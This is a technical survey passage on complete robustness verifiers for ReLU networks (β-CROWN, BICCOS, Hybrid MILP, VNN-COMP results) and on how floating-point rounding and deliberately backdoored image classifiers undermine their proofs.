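On a PGD-trained network with 4,804 ReLUs, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues left 3% of the MNIST images undecided. Most newer complete verifiers replace the linear programs in branch and bound with bounds that take less computation, and they compute these for hundreds of branches at once on a graphics processor (GPU). This has let researchers prove robustness for many images on PGD-trained networks with more than 16,000 ReLUs, though usually not for enough of them to give an exact robust accuracy.

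### Bounds without linear programs

Linear bound propagation encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line is the one the linear relaxation uses. The lower line is α times the ReLU's input, where the slope α can be anything from 0 to 1. To bound the margin from below, the verifier starts at the output and works backwards. It replaces a ReLU by its lower line where a larger output would raise the margin, and by its upper line where it would reduce the margin. In the end only a linear function of the pixels is left, $m(x') \ge a \cdot x' + c$, and its minimum over the ball around $x$ has a simple formula (ignoring the limits on pixel values):

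$$a \cdot x + c - \varepsilon \sum_j |a_j| .$$

For the two-input network used to explain the solvers, this linear function is $0.5x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 0.85$. It equals 0.15 at the centre of the square, and its coefficients sum to 2, so the bound at ε = 0.1 is 0.15 − 2 × 0.1 = −0.05, the same as the linear program gave.

In deeper networks, bound propagation with fixed slopes usually gives looser bounds than a linear program. α-CROWN therefore adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the bound. Any slopes between 0 and 1 give a valid bound, so the verifier can stop the ascent at any step.

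### One branching step

When a verifier branches, it adds a constraint such as "this ReLU is off". The formula above ignores that constraint because it minimises over the whole ball. β-CROWN, published in 2021, brings the constraint back with a multiplier β. Suppose the branch requires $g(x) \le 0$ and the verifier wants a lower bound on a linear function $F(x)$. For any β of zero or more,

$$F(x) \ge F(x) + \beta\, g(x)$$

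wherever the constraint holds. The right-hand side is again linear, so the verifier can minimise it over the whole ball with the same formula. A good β makes the bound tight, and a bad one only makes it loose.

Zhou and colleagues work through a small example, with $x_1$ between −1 and 2 and $x_2$ between −2 and 1:

$$f = \max(z_1, 0) - \max(z_2, 0), \qquad z_1 = x_1 - 7x_2 + 6, \qquad z_2 = 5x_1 - x_2 - 7 .$$

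The task is to show that $f$ is never negative. Bound propagation with both lower slopes set to 1 gives $f \ge -19/6$, which is inconclusive, so the verifier splits on the first ReLU.

In the branch where this ReLU is off, $z_1 \le 0$ and $f$ can be negative only if $z_2$ is positive. Over the whole box, $z_2$ can be as high as 5. But in this branch $z_2 \le z_2 - \beta z_1$, and the verifier can choose β:

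| β | $z_2 - \beta z_1$ | Maximum over the box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5x_1 - x_2 - 7$ | 5 |
| 1/7 | $(34x_1 - 55)/7$ | 13/7 |
| 5 | $34x_2 - 37$ | −3 |

With β = 5, the bound shows that $z_2$ is always negative in this branch, so both ReLUs are off, $f$ is zero, and the verifier can close the branch. The best β is easy to find because the bound changes slope only where one of the coefficients changes sign, here at β = 1/7 and β = 5. With $n$ inputs, sorting these points takes $O(n \log n)$ time. If a branch has several constraints, the verifier improves one multiplier at a time, which may not reach the optimum.

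Zhou and colleagues follow only this branch. In the other branch, the corner (2, 1) gives $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 2$, so $f = -1$. A complete verifier would therefore find a counterexample and stop.

In practice, β-CROWN uses the multipliers only to bound the network's output and keeps the bounds on hidden ReLUs that it computed at the start. There are far more hidden ReLUs than outputs, so updating all their bounds in every branch would take too long. Clip-and-Verify, the verifier of Zhou and colleagues, applies the multipliers to a selected set of hidden ReLUs, as in the example. It can also shrink the input box. In the example, $z_1 \le 0$ is possible only if $x_1 \le 1$ and $x_2 \ge 5/7$, and over this smaller box $z_2$ is at most about −2.7. This bound is slightly looser than −3 but still shows that the second ReLU is off.

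A linear program for the same branch would have a variable for every pixel and every ReLU, and the solver would have to work towards a consistent solution. With fixed multipliers, computing a bound takes one backward pass through the network and a sum, and a GPU can do this for many branches together. When Zhou and colleagues used Gurobi to tighten the bounds, with a limit of ten simplex iterations, each round took 2.47 seconds, compared with 0.0028 seconds for their own routine. The average error of the bounds was below 0.001 with both.

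### Cutting planes and a few exact ReLUs

Bounds that treat each ReLU separately lose information about which ReLU outputs can occur together. PRIMA, a 2022 verifier, adds constraints that each cover several ReLUs. GCP-CROWN, also from 2022, extends β-CROWN to handle cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that tighten the relaxation, like those of Anderson and colleagues. It takes these inequalities from the mixed-integer solver CPLEX and gives each one its own multiplier.

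A later verifier, BICCOS, derives cuts from branches it has already closed. Suppose it has proved that no counterexample exists with ReLUs 3 and 7 on and ReLU 12 off. If $a_i$ is 1 when ReLU $i$ is on and 0 when it is off, the inequality

$$a_3 + a_7 - a_{12} \le 1$$

excludes this combination from every other branch.

*Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) returned to mixed-integer programming, but gave binary variables to only a few ReLUs and relaxed the rest. The method bounds each neuron with its own small program, layer by layer, and uses these bounds to tighten the programs for later layers.

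To choose which few ReLUs to make exact, the method first solves the fully relaxed program. It then compares each ReLU's output in this solution with the correct output for its input, and scores the ReLU by the estimated effect of the difference on the bound. In the two-input network, the relaxed solution at (0.4, 0.4) gives $h_1$ = 0.1, but the correct value is 0. Since $h_1$ enters the margin with weight −1, its score is 0.1. Making this ReLU exact raises the bound by the same amount, from −0.05 to 0.05. In general, making one ReLU exact can improve the bound by less than its score but never by more, so adding a binary variable only for a ReLU with a score of zero does not improve the bound.

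On one CIFAR-10 image, choosing four ReLUs by this score gave bounds as tight as choosing 24 by an older rule based on weights and ranges. For every reasonable time limit Liao and colleagues tried on this image, their partial programs gave better bounds than a full mixed-integer program stopped early.

The full procedure, Hybrid MILP, first runs α,β-CROWN, a tool that combines the bound-propagation methods above, for 10 or 30 seconds. It then uses partial mixed-integer programs only on the images still undecided. Because these programs relax most ReLUs, this second stage can prove robustness but cannot find adversarial examples.

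### One network under successive verifiers

In 2020, Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues released a set of PGD-trained convolutional networks that have become a standard test. The set includes a small architecture, CNN-A, for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and a larger one, CNN-B, for CIFAR-10 only. The networks labelled "Adv" were not trained to be easy to verify. CNN-B-Adv has 16,634 ReLUs and more than two million parameters.

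The table shows results for CNN-B-Adv at ε = 2/255. "Survived attack" is the upper bound on robust accuracy reported with each set of results.

| Verifier | Proved robust | Survived attack | Undecided | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDP-FO (2020) | 32.8% | 65% | 32.2% | over 25 hours |
| PRIMA (2022) | 38% | 65% | 27% | 344 s |
| β-CROWN (2021) | 47.0% | 65% | 18.0% | 8.3 s |
| GCP-CROWN (2022) | 49.5% | 65% | 15.5% | 12.2 s |
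| BICCOS (2024) | 51.0% | 65% | 14.0% | 10.8 s |
| Clip-and-Verify with BICCOS (2025) | 51.5% | 65% | 13.5% | 7.7 s |
| α,β-CROWN, 30 s limit, other images | 40% | 62% | 22% | 8.7 s |
| α,β-CROWN, 2,000 s limit, other images | 42% | 62% | 20% | 373 s |
| Hybrid MILP (2025), other images | 51% | 62% | 11% | 417 s |

The first two rows come from a 2022 comparison that Liao and colleagues quote. Zhou and colleagues ran the next four verifiers on the same hardware, with a limit of 200 seconds per image. Liao and colleagues obtained the results in the last three rows using the first 100 CIFAR-10 test images.

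The largest improvement came with β-CROWN, which proved robustness for more images than PRIMA in much less time. Newer hardware and software explain only part of the speedup, because in the 2022 comparison β-CROWN took 32 seconds per image, about a tenth of PRIMA's time. Later methods added less. From β-CROWN to Clip-and-Verify with BICCOS, the share of images proved robust rose by 4.5 points, and the average number of branches explored per proved image fell from 7,256 to 2,678.

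Running the older method, α,β-CROWN, for longer helps little. It proved robustness for 34% of the images with a limit of 10 seconds, 40% with 30 seconds and 42% with 2,000 seconds. The number of branches it can process grows only in proportion to the time.

Hybrid MILP nearly halved the undecided share on the same images. Comparing Hybrid MILP with Clip-and-Verify is harder because the images and machines differ, and Zhou and colleagues averaged times only over proved images. Among the images that survived attack, Hybrid MILP left 18% undecided and Clip-and-Verify with BICCOS left 21%. If every undecided image used the full 200 seconds, Clip-and-Verify would have averaged about 30 seconds over all images, less than a tenth of Hybrid MILP's time.

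On the other PGD-trained networks, the verifiers came much closer to an exact answer. The table gives the share of images proved robust in Zhou and colleagues' comparison, with the mean time per proved image in brackets. The radius is 0.3 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. Networks marked "-4" have the same architectures as the other CIFAR-10 networks but different training settings.

| Network | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | Clip-and-Verify with BICCOS | Survived attack |
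|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 71.0% (4.3 s) | 71.5% (6.6 s) | 76.0% (6.9 s) | 76.0% (6.4 s) | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 45.5% (5.3 s) | 48.5% (4.8 s) | 48.5% (3.9 s) | 48.5% (3.1 s) | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv-4 | 46.5% (1.3 s) | 48.5% (2.6 s) | 48.5% (1.6 s) | 48.5% (1.3 s) | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv-4 | 55.0% (2.9 s) | 58.5% (7.0 s) | 59.5% (4.7 s) | 60.5% (5.6 s) | 63.5% |

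### What became of the undecided images

If better verifiers had mostly found adversarial examples for the undecided images, the attack estimates for larger networks would have been too high. The percentages move in steps of half a point, which fits 200 images per network. On that basis, the counts are:

| Network | Undecided with β-CROWN | Since proved robust | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
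| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv-4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv-4 | 17 | 11 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 36 | 9 | 27 |

β-CROWN left 79 images undecided, and the newest verifier left 40 fewer, all because of additional proofs. This is partly because Zhou and colleagues use one upper bound per network for every verifier, so their table would not show any new adversarial example a verifier found. For CNN-B-Adv, the upper bound of 65% is the same as in the 2022 comparison. Either the later verifiers found no adversarial examples for these images, or nobody updated the figure.

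The proofs hold regardless of how the failures were counted. On the four networks other than CNN-B-Adv, at least 31 of the 43 undecided images turned out to be robust. Most of the unresolved images were also robust on the small fully connected network of Tjeng and colleagues.

The MNIST result is more surprising. At ε = 0.3, the exact robust accuracy of CNN-A-Adv on these images is between 76.0% and 76.5%, so the upper limit is at most half a point too high. On the small MNIST networks of Xiao and colleagues, PGD overestimated robust accuracy at the same radius by at least 7.8 points. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If one of the 153 surviving images is vulnerable, the vulnerable share of survivors in the full test set could plausibly be as high as about 3%, but that would make the estimate only a little over two points too high.

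One possible explanation is that the attack on CNN-A-Adv was stronger. Another is that the weight penalty and pruning Xiao and colleagues used in training made their networks' gradients more misleading.

For CNN-B-Adv, it is still unknown how many vulnerable images the attacks missed. Of the 100 images Liao and colleagues used, the network classifies 78 correctly without an attack, and attacks broke 16 of those. Hybrid MILP proved 51 robust and left 11 undecided. The attacks therefore missed between 0 and 11 vulnerable images, or at most 41% of all the vulnerable ones. Hybrid MILP left nine fewer images undecided than the 2,000-second run of α,β-CROWN, but this is no evidence that the remaining 11 are robust, because Hybrid MILP's second stage could not have broken any image.

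### Competition results and SMT-based tools

Each year, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition compares tools on the same problems, using hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools. The regular track had 16 benchmarks, and the best tool on each scored 100 points. α,β-CROWN, which now includes Clip-and-Verify, won with 1,566.9 points, followed by NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4.

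NeuralSAT is built like an SMT solver, but it uses bounds on the network to check whether a counterexample is still possible. It also learns a rule from each contradiction, and BICCOS uses the same idea to generate its cuts. Like α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT runs on a GPU. SMT solvers and branch-and-bound verifiers are therefore more alike than they were when Reluplex and the first mixed-integer verifiers appeared.

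Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, was not among the seven tools. It does well on small networks but poorly on large ones. Zhou and colleagues list earlier competition results for ACAS Xu, the aircraft networks on which Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex. Marabou verified 134 properties in a total of 1,342 seconds, and NeuralSAT verified 138 in 1,317 seconds. Clip-and-Verify later verified 139 in 150 seconds. On the competition's CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks, Marabou verified no instances, while Clip-and-Verify with BICCOS verified 131 and 144, respectively.

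Liao and colleagues also ran Marabou on a fully connected MNIST network with five layers of 100 ReLUs. With a limit of 10,000 seconds per image, Marabou proved robustness for 28% of the images and a full mixed-integer program for 40%. Hybrid MILP proved it for 77%, taking 46 seconds per image on average.

The competition's main ranking provides little evidence about plain adversarial training, because the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet classifiers in the regular track were trained using CROWN bounds. The clearest example of a PGD-trained image classifier was a two-layer CIFAR-10 vision transformer in the extended track, which did not count towards the scores above. Vision transformers split an image into patches and compute how the patches relate to each other. This one classifies 59.78% of the images correctly. A second transformer in the same benchmark was trained with PGD and a small added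 interval-bound term.

This benchmark is useful because its designers removed almost every image that PGD could break with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts at ε = 1/255, and also those that simple bound propagation could prove robust. On a transformer from this benchmark with about 76,000 parameters, Zhou and colleagues proved 61% of the instances, compared with 59% for β-CROWN. They did not say which of the two transformers it was, so the interval-bound term may have helped. At least on this network, most of the images that PGD could not break and simple bound propagation could not prove robust were in fact robust.

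### The present size limit

The robust accuracy of Tjeng and colleagues' fully connected network, which has 400 ReLUs, is known exactly for all 10,000 test images. Among the larger PGD-trained networks covered here, CNN-B-Adv-4 comes closest to an exact result, with a robust accuracy between 60.5% and 63.5% on 200 images. Tjeng and colleagues' convolutional MNIST network also had a range of three points, with 4,804 ReLUs and a limit of 1,200 seconds per image. Verifiers can now reach about the same precision on a network with three and a half times as many ReLUs in a sixth of the time per image, although the dataset and radius differ and the sample is much smaller.

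The number of ReLUs is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, so this size is not a firm limit in either direction. Liao and colleagues included a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs, on which α,β-CROWN settled every image in about two seconds at ε = 8/255. But this network was built with certified training and correctly classifies only 29% of the unperturbed images. On the MNIST network with 500 ReLUs, the same tool left half of the images undecided at ε = 0.026 with a limit of 2,000 seconds. Liao and colleagues do not describe that network as adversarially trained. Tjeng and colleagues' PGD-trained network had nearly as many ReLUs and took less than four seconds per image at a radius almost four times as large, though it had only two hidden layers and was trained with a weight penalty.

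Verifiers still cannot prove the robustness of more accurate PGD-trained networks. CNN-B-Adv classifies 78% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 62% under attack at ε = 2/255. The PGD-trained network of Mao and colleagues scored more than ten points higher on both measures at the same radius, but their verifier proved none of the ten tested images robust, so the attack result is the only estimate of that network's robustness.

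Networks in ordinary use can be far larger. VGG-16, a classic classifier for full-sized photographs, has 138 million parameters, almost 70 times as many as CNN-B-Adv. The competition includes VGG-16, but the problems set for it range from changes to a single pixel to changes to the whole image, according to Kaulen and colleagues' competition report. A proof for one changed pixel covers only a tiny part of the perturbation set used in adversarial training.

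## How far an exact result can be trusted

When a solver computes an exact robust accuracy, the adversarial examples it finds deserve more trust than its reports that an image is robust. Anyone can check an adversarial example by running the network on it and seeing whether the label is wrong. Running the network can't confirm that an image is robust, so the reader has to trust the solver's code, its numerical tolerances, and its assumption that the network computes with real numbers.

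For the fully connected network with an exact adversarial error of 9.74%, a laptop could check the 572 adversarial examples in seconds, but it could not check the 9,026 proofs this way. If the adversarial examples are valid, the true error is at least 9.74%, and it is higher only if some of the proofs are wrong.

### Where rounding enters

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision (32 bits) cannot represent $2^{24} + 1$, so it computes $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ as 0, while double precision (64 bits) gives 1. The result also depends on the order of operations. In double precision, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ gives 0, but $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1.

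Solvers round in this way, and they also typically accept a constraint as satisfied if the violation is within a small tolerance, say one millionth. In the two-input network used to explain the solvers, the worst margin is 0.25 − 2ε, which is 0.0000002 at ε = 0.1249999. The network is robust there, but a solver with that tolerance may report a counterexample. Rounding can also cause the more dangerous mistake of closing a branch that may contain an adversarial example. This happens when the branch's true lower bound is slightly negative but the solver computes a slightly positive one.

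Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, pointed out that verifiers prove statements about a theoretical network that uses real-valued arithmetic. The deployed network rounds its intermediate results, and the order of its additions can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of images it processes at once. A property proved for the theoretical network can therefore fail for the deployed one, even if the verifier uses exact arithmetic.

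### Networks built to deceive a verifier

Researchers have built networks that turn these small errors into large ones. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) describes networks that trigger numerical errors inside the mixed-integer solver, so it misses a backdoor, a hidden part of the network that changes its predictions. Szász and colleagues instead built backdoors that exploit the difference between the theoretical network and the deployed one.

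"Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier" starts from a small convolutional MNIST network, with certified training for ε = 0.1, that Tjeng and colleagues had used to evaluate their mixed-integer verifier. It adds a neuron that computes $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$, connected so that an output of 0 changes the predicted label. The altered network classifies 98.11% of the test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. A verifier that works in double precision analyses only the normal behaviour.

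Other backdoors depend on the order of additions. One neuron adds 512 copies of 2/512, then adds $2^{53}$ and subtracts it. In that order every step is exact and the result is 2. If $2^{53}$ comes first, rounding discards each small number and the result is 0, which activates the backdoor. Interval arithmetic in the written order returns exactly 2, so the verifier misses the possible result of 0. A simpler backdoor of this type made the accuracy depend on batch size. With PyTorch on a graphics processor, the network correctly classified 0.11% of the images when it processed them one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

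Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations on the first 100 MNIST test images. Every configuration missed the precision backdoor and the hardest of the three order backdoors, and every one found the easiest order backdoor. Four configurations found the middle one, which they attributed to luck. The hardest order backdoor did not activate in any of the eight environments they tried, so it is a possible failure that nobody has observed. They argued that verifiers should still find it, because listing every order a complex system might use is very hard.

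The same test included the backdoored network of Zombori and colleagues. MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, missed the backdoor, as did two other verifiers that use an optimisation solver. Four verifiers based on bound propagation found it when run in double precision.

These attacks matter when a network comes from an untrusted source. They need weights chosen to exploit rounding, such as a huge number that cancels exactly, and ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such weights. Researchers who adversarially train their own networks need to know how much harm ordinary rounding can do.

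### How many images could be wrong

Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found false proofs by adjusting the brightness of test images. The verifier declared the adjusted image robust even though its perturbation set contained an adversarial example. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found false proofs for unaltered MNIST images on a network trained in the ordinary way, with 100 hidden units per layer.

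For each image, they moved in steps of 0.00001 until the label changed, then used a Gurobi-based verifier to check robustness up to that distance. The network was never robust that far, but the verifier reported that it was for 1,531 of 9,671 images (16%).

The test put every image right at the limit, where even a tiny error can change the answer, so its error rate is not the one to expect at a fixed ε. Jin and colleagues also computed the $\ell_2$ distances in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so some of their adversarial examples may lie just outside the verified ball.

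At a fixed ε, ordinary rounding endangers only the proofs for images whose nearest adversarial example is almost exactly at distance ε. No study has measured how many such images there are, but the published counts allow an estimate. On the fully connected network, 572 correctly classified images have a minimum distortion between 0 and 0.1. If these distortions are evenly spread, each interval of 0.00001 contains about 0.06 of an image:

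| Verifier misses adversarial examples up to this far inside ε | Expected false proofs among 10,000 images |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.06 |
| 0.0001 | 0.6 |
| 0.001 | 6 |

The first row matches the step size of Jin and colleagues, whose verifier was still right on five sixths of the images. They used a different network and distance measure, and the distortions may not be evenly spread. Even if the distortions were ten times as dense near 0.1, the first row would give less than one image, so rounding probably affects the exact figure by less than 0.01 percentage points. The 71 vulnerable images that PGD missed on this network do not depend on the proofs, since each comes with an adversarial example.

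The effect of a programming error has no such bound. The figure for this network changed by six images between two versions of the paper by Tjeng and colleagues. By the same estimate, rounding could explain the difference only if one version had missed adversarial examples as much as 0.001 inside the limit, so a change in the network or the software is a more likely explanation.

### A stress test with known answers

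Wrong answers are hard to detect in a benchmark whose correct answers are unknown. The annual verification competition takes a majority vote when tools disagree for numerical reasons, and treats a problem as robust if no tool finds a valid counterexample. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) instead constructed networks whose robustness they could establish without the tested verifiers.

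One construction uses pairs of ReLUs whose inputs are $\gamma + u$ and $\gamma - u$, where $u$ depends on the perturbation and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. The two inputs sum to $2\gamma$, so the larger one is at least $\gamma$. The network takes the larger output of each pair, uses the smallest of these values as the correct label's logit, and fixes all other logits at zero. The margin is therefore at least $\gamma$ for every input. A verifier that bounds each ReLU separately must allow for both ReLUs in a pair being off, which never happens in the network. PyRAT solved all 14 problems of this kind, while α,β-CROWN solved 13, Marabou solved 2 and nnenum solved none.

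The full test had 225 robust problems of nine kinds, with a limit of 600 seconds each.

| Verifier | Proved robust | Wrongly called not robust | Undecided | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

Troxell and colleagues attributed many of the eight wrong answers to numerical tolerances. For example, several verifiers failed when ε was 99.9% of the distance to the nearest adversarial example. At ε = 0.1, the two values would differ by only 0.0001.

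Some of the labels are less certain than the construction with pairs suggests. For 31 problems, a mixed-integer solver computed the distance to the nearest adversarial example, so those labels rely on the same kind of software they are used to test. For another 22, the label relies on a numerical search that found no adversarial example from 50 random starting points, which is the same kind of evidence as a failed attack.

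The test included only robust problems, so it could not reveal false proofs of robustness, which are the more serious mistake. When Troxell and colleagues separately tried problems that were not robust, they found false proofs caused by a bug in one popular verifier. They did not name the verifier, to keep their paper anonymous for peer review.

The bug affected problems in which the attacker can succeed in several ways, such as by reaching any of nine wrong labels. The verifier checked these options in turn in a mixed-integer step but reported only the last result. If the attacker could make the network label an image a 3 but not a 9, and the 9 was checked last, the verifier declared the image robust. The developers have since fixed the bug. An error like this can affect many images at once, however large their margins, so the estimate for rounding does not cover it.

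### Remedies and their costs

The safeguard that takes the least computation is to run the network on every adversarial example the solver returns. This takes one pass per image and has to use the deployed program, with the same precision and hardware. The evaluator must also confirm that the image lies within the perturbation set. This is easy for the $\ell_\infty$ distance, which needs one subtraction per pixel, but harder for the $\ell_2$ distance, which adds up hundreds of squares and can be rounded down. If a counterexample fails either check, the image remains undecided.

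Checking a proof requires a certificate, a record of the argument that a separate and much simpler program can verify. For the two-input network at ε = 0.1, both inputs are at least 2/5, and two lines are enough:

$$\text{first ReLU off:} \quad m = x_1 + x_2 - \tfrac34 \ge \tfrac45 - \tfrac34 = \tfrac1{20},$$

$$\text{first ReLU on:} \quad m = 2x_2 - \tfrac34 \ge \tfrac45 - \tfrac34 = \tfrac1{20}.$$

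The checker can use exact fractions, so rounding and tolerances don't affect the result. For a larger network, the certificate must give multipliers for each closed branch that combine the branch's constraints into a positive lower bound on the margin. It must also include a proof of every bound the verifier used to treat a ReLU as stable.

Certificates get longer as images get harder to verify. The hardest image on the fully connected network took 103,481 nodes, which would mean around 50,000 closed branches if each split produced two. A certificate would have exposed the bug that Troxell and colleagues found, because the verifier could not have supplied a valid proof for the label the attacker could reach. The backdoors of Szász and colleagues would have gone undetected, because a certificate still describes the theoretical network.

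A verifier can also make its own arithmetic safe by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Jin and colleagues tested this on random linear classifiers, and their attack found no adversarial examples inside the radius the verifier reported as safe. Without the rounding, the attack found them for about half of the larger classifiers, again with distances computed in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. They did not test the rounding on neural networks, where the bounds would widen further at each layer and leave the solver with more branches to explore.

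Subtracting a small amount from the computed radius takes less computation but is not safe in general. Jin and colleagues constructed linear classifiers with an adversarial example more than 0.1 inside the computed radius.

An exact result covers the deployed network only if the verifier models how that network rounds. Szász and colleagues proved that interval arithmetic is sound for a sum computed by the deployed network if it uses the same precision and order of additions. If the order can vary, the verifier must find the order that gives the most extreme result, which they suspect is NP-hard.

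A cruder method avoids that search. For a sum of $n$ numbers, the total rounding error in any order is at most about

$$(n-1)\,u \sum_i |x_i| ,$$

where $u$ is the largest relative error of one addition, $2^{-53}$ in double precision. Applied to the backdoor neuron with 512 small numbers, this allows an error of about 1,000 around the true value of 2. The verifier could then no longer rule out 0. On an ordinary network the allowance is much smaller, but it is still pessimistic and grows with depth. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit, though this means deploying a different kind of network.

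### What a perfect solver would leave open

Even without numerical errors, a proof covers only the perturbation set that the evaluator chose. For example, a proof for ε = 0.1 usually doesn't cover the same digit shifted sideways by one pixel. A person would hardly notice the shift, but it can change pixels at the edges of the digit's strokes by nearly their full range.

Tjeng and colleagues' verifier can handle other perturbations, such as filters applied to the whole image, if a finite number of flat-sided regions describes all the possible perturbed images. They left open how to define a set that contains the images people would consider similar to the original.

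A proof at ε = 0.1 also leaves larger radii open. The minimum distortion settles every radius, but only for one distance measure.

The proofs cover only the tested images. If the 10,000 MNIST test digits are a random sample, the exact robust accuracy of 90.26% estimates the accuracy on new digits from the same source to within about 0.6 percentage points. That margin is about 60 test images, far more than rounding is likely to affect. Digits from another source, such as a different scanner, could give a quite different result.

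A proof applies only to the exact weights that were verified. Further training, pruning or conversion to low-precision integers produces a different network, which has to be verified again. For the fully connected network, this would take another ten hours.
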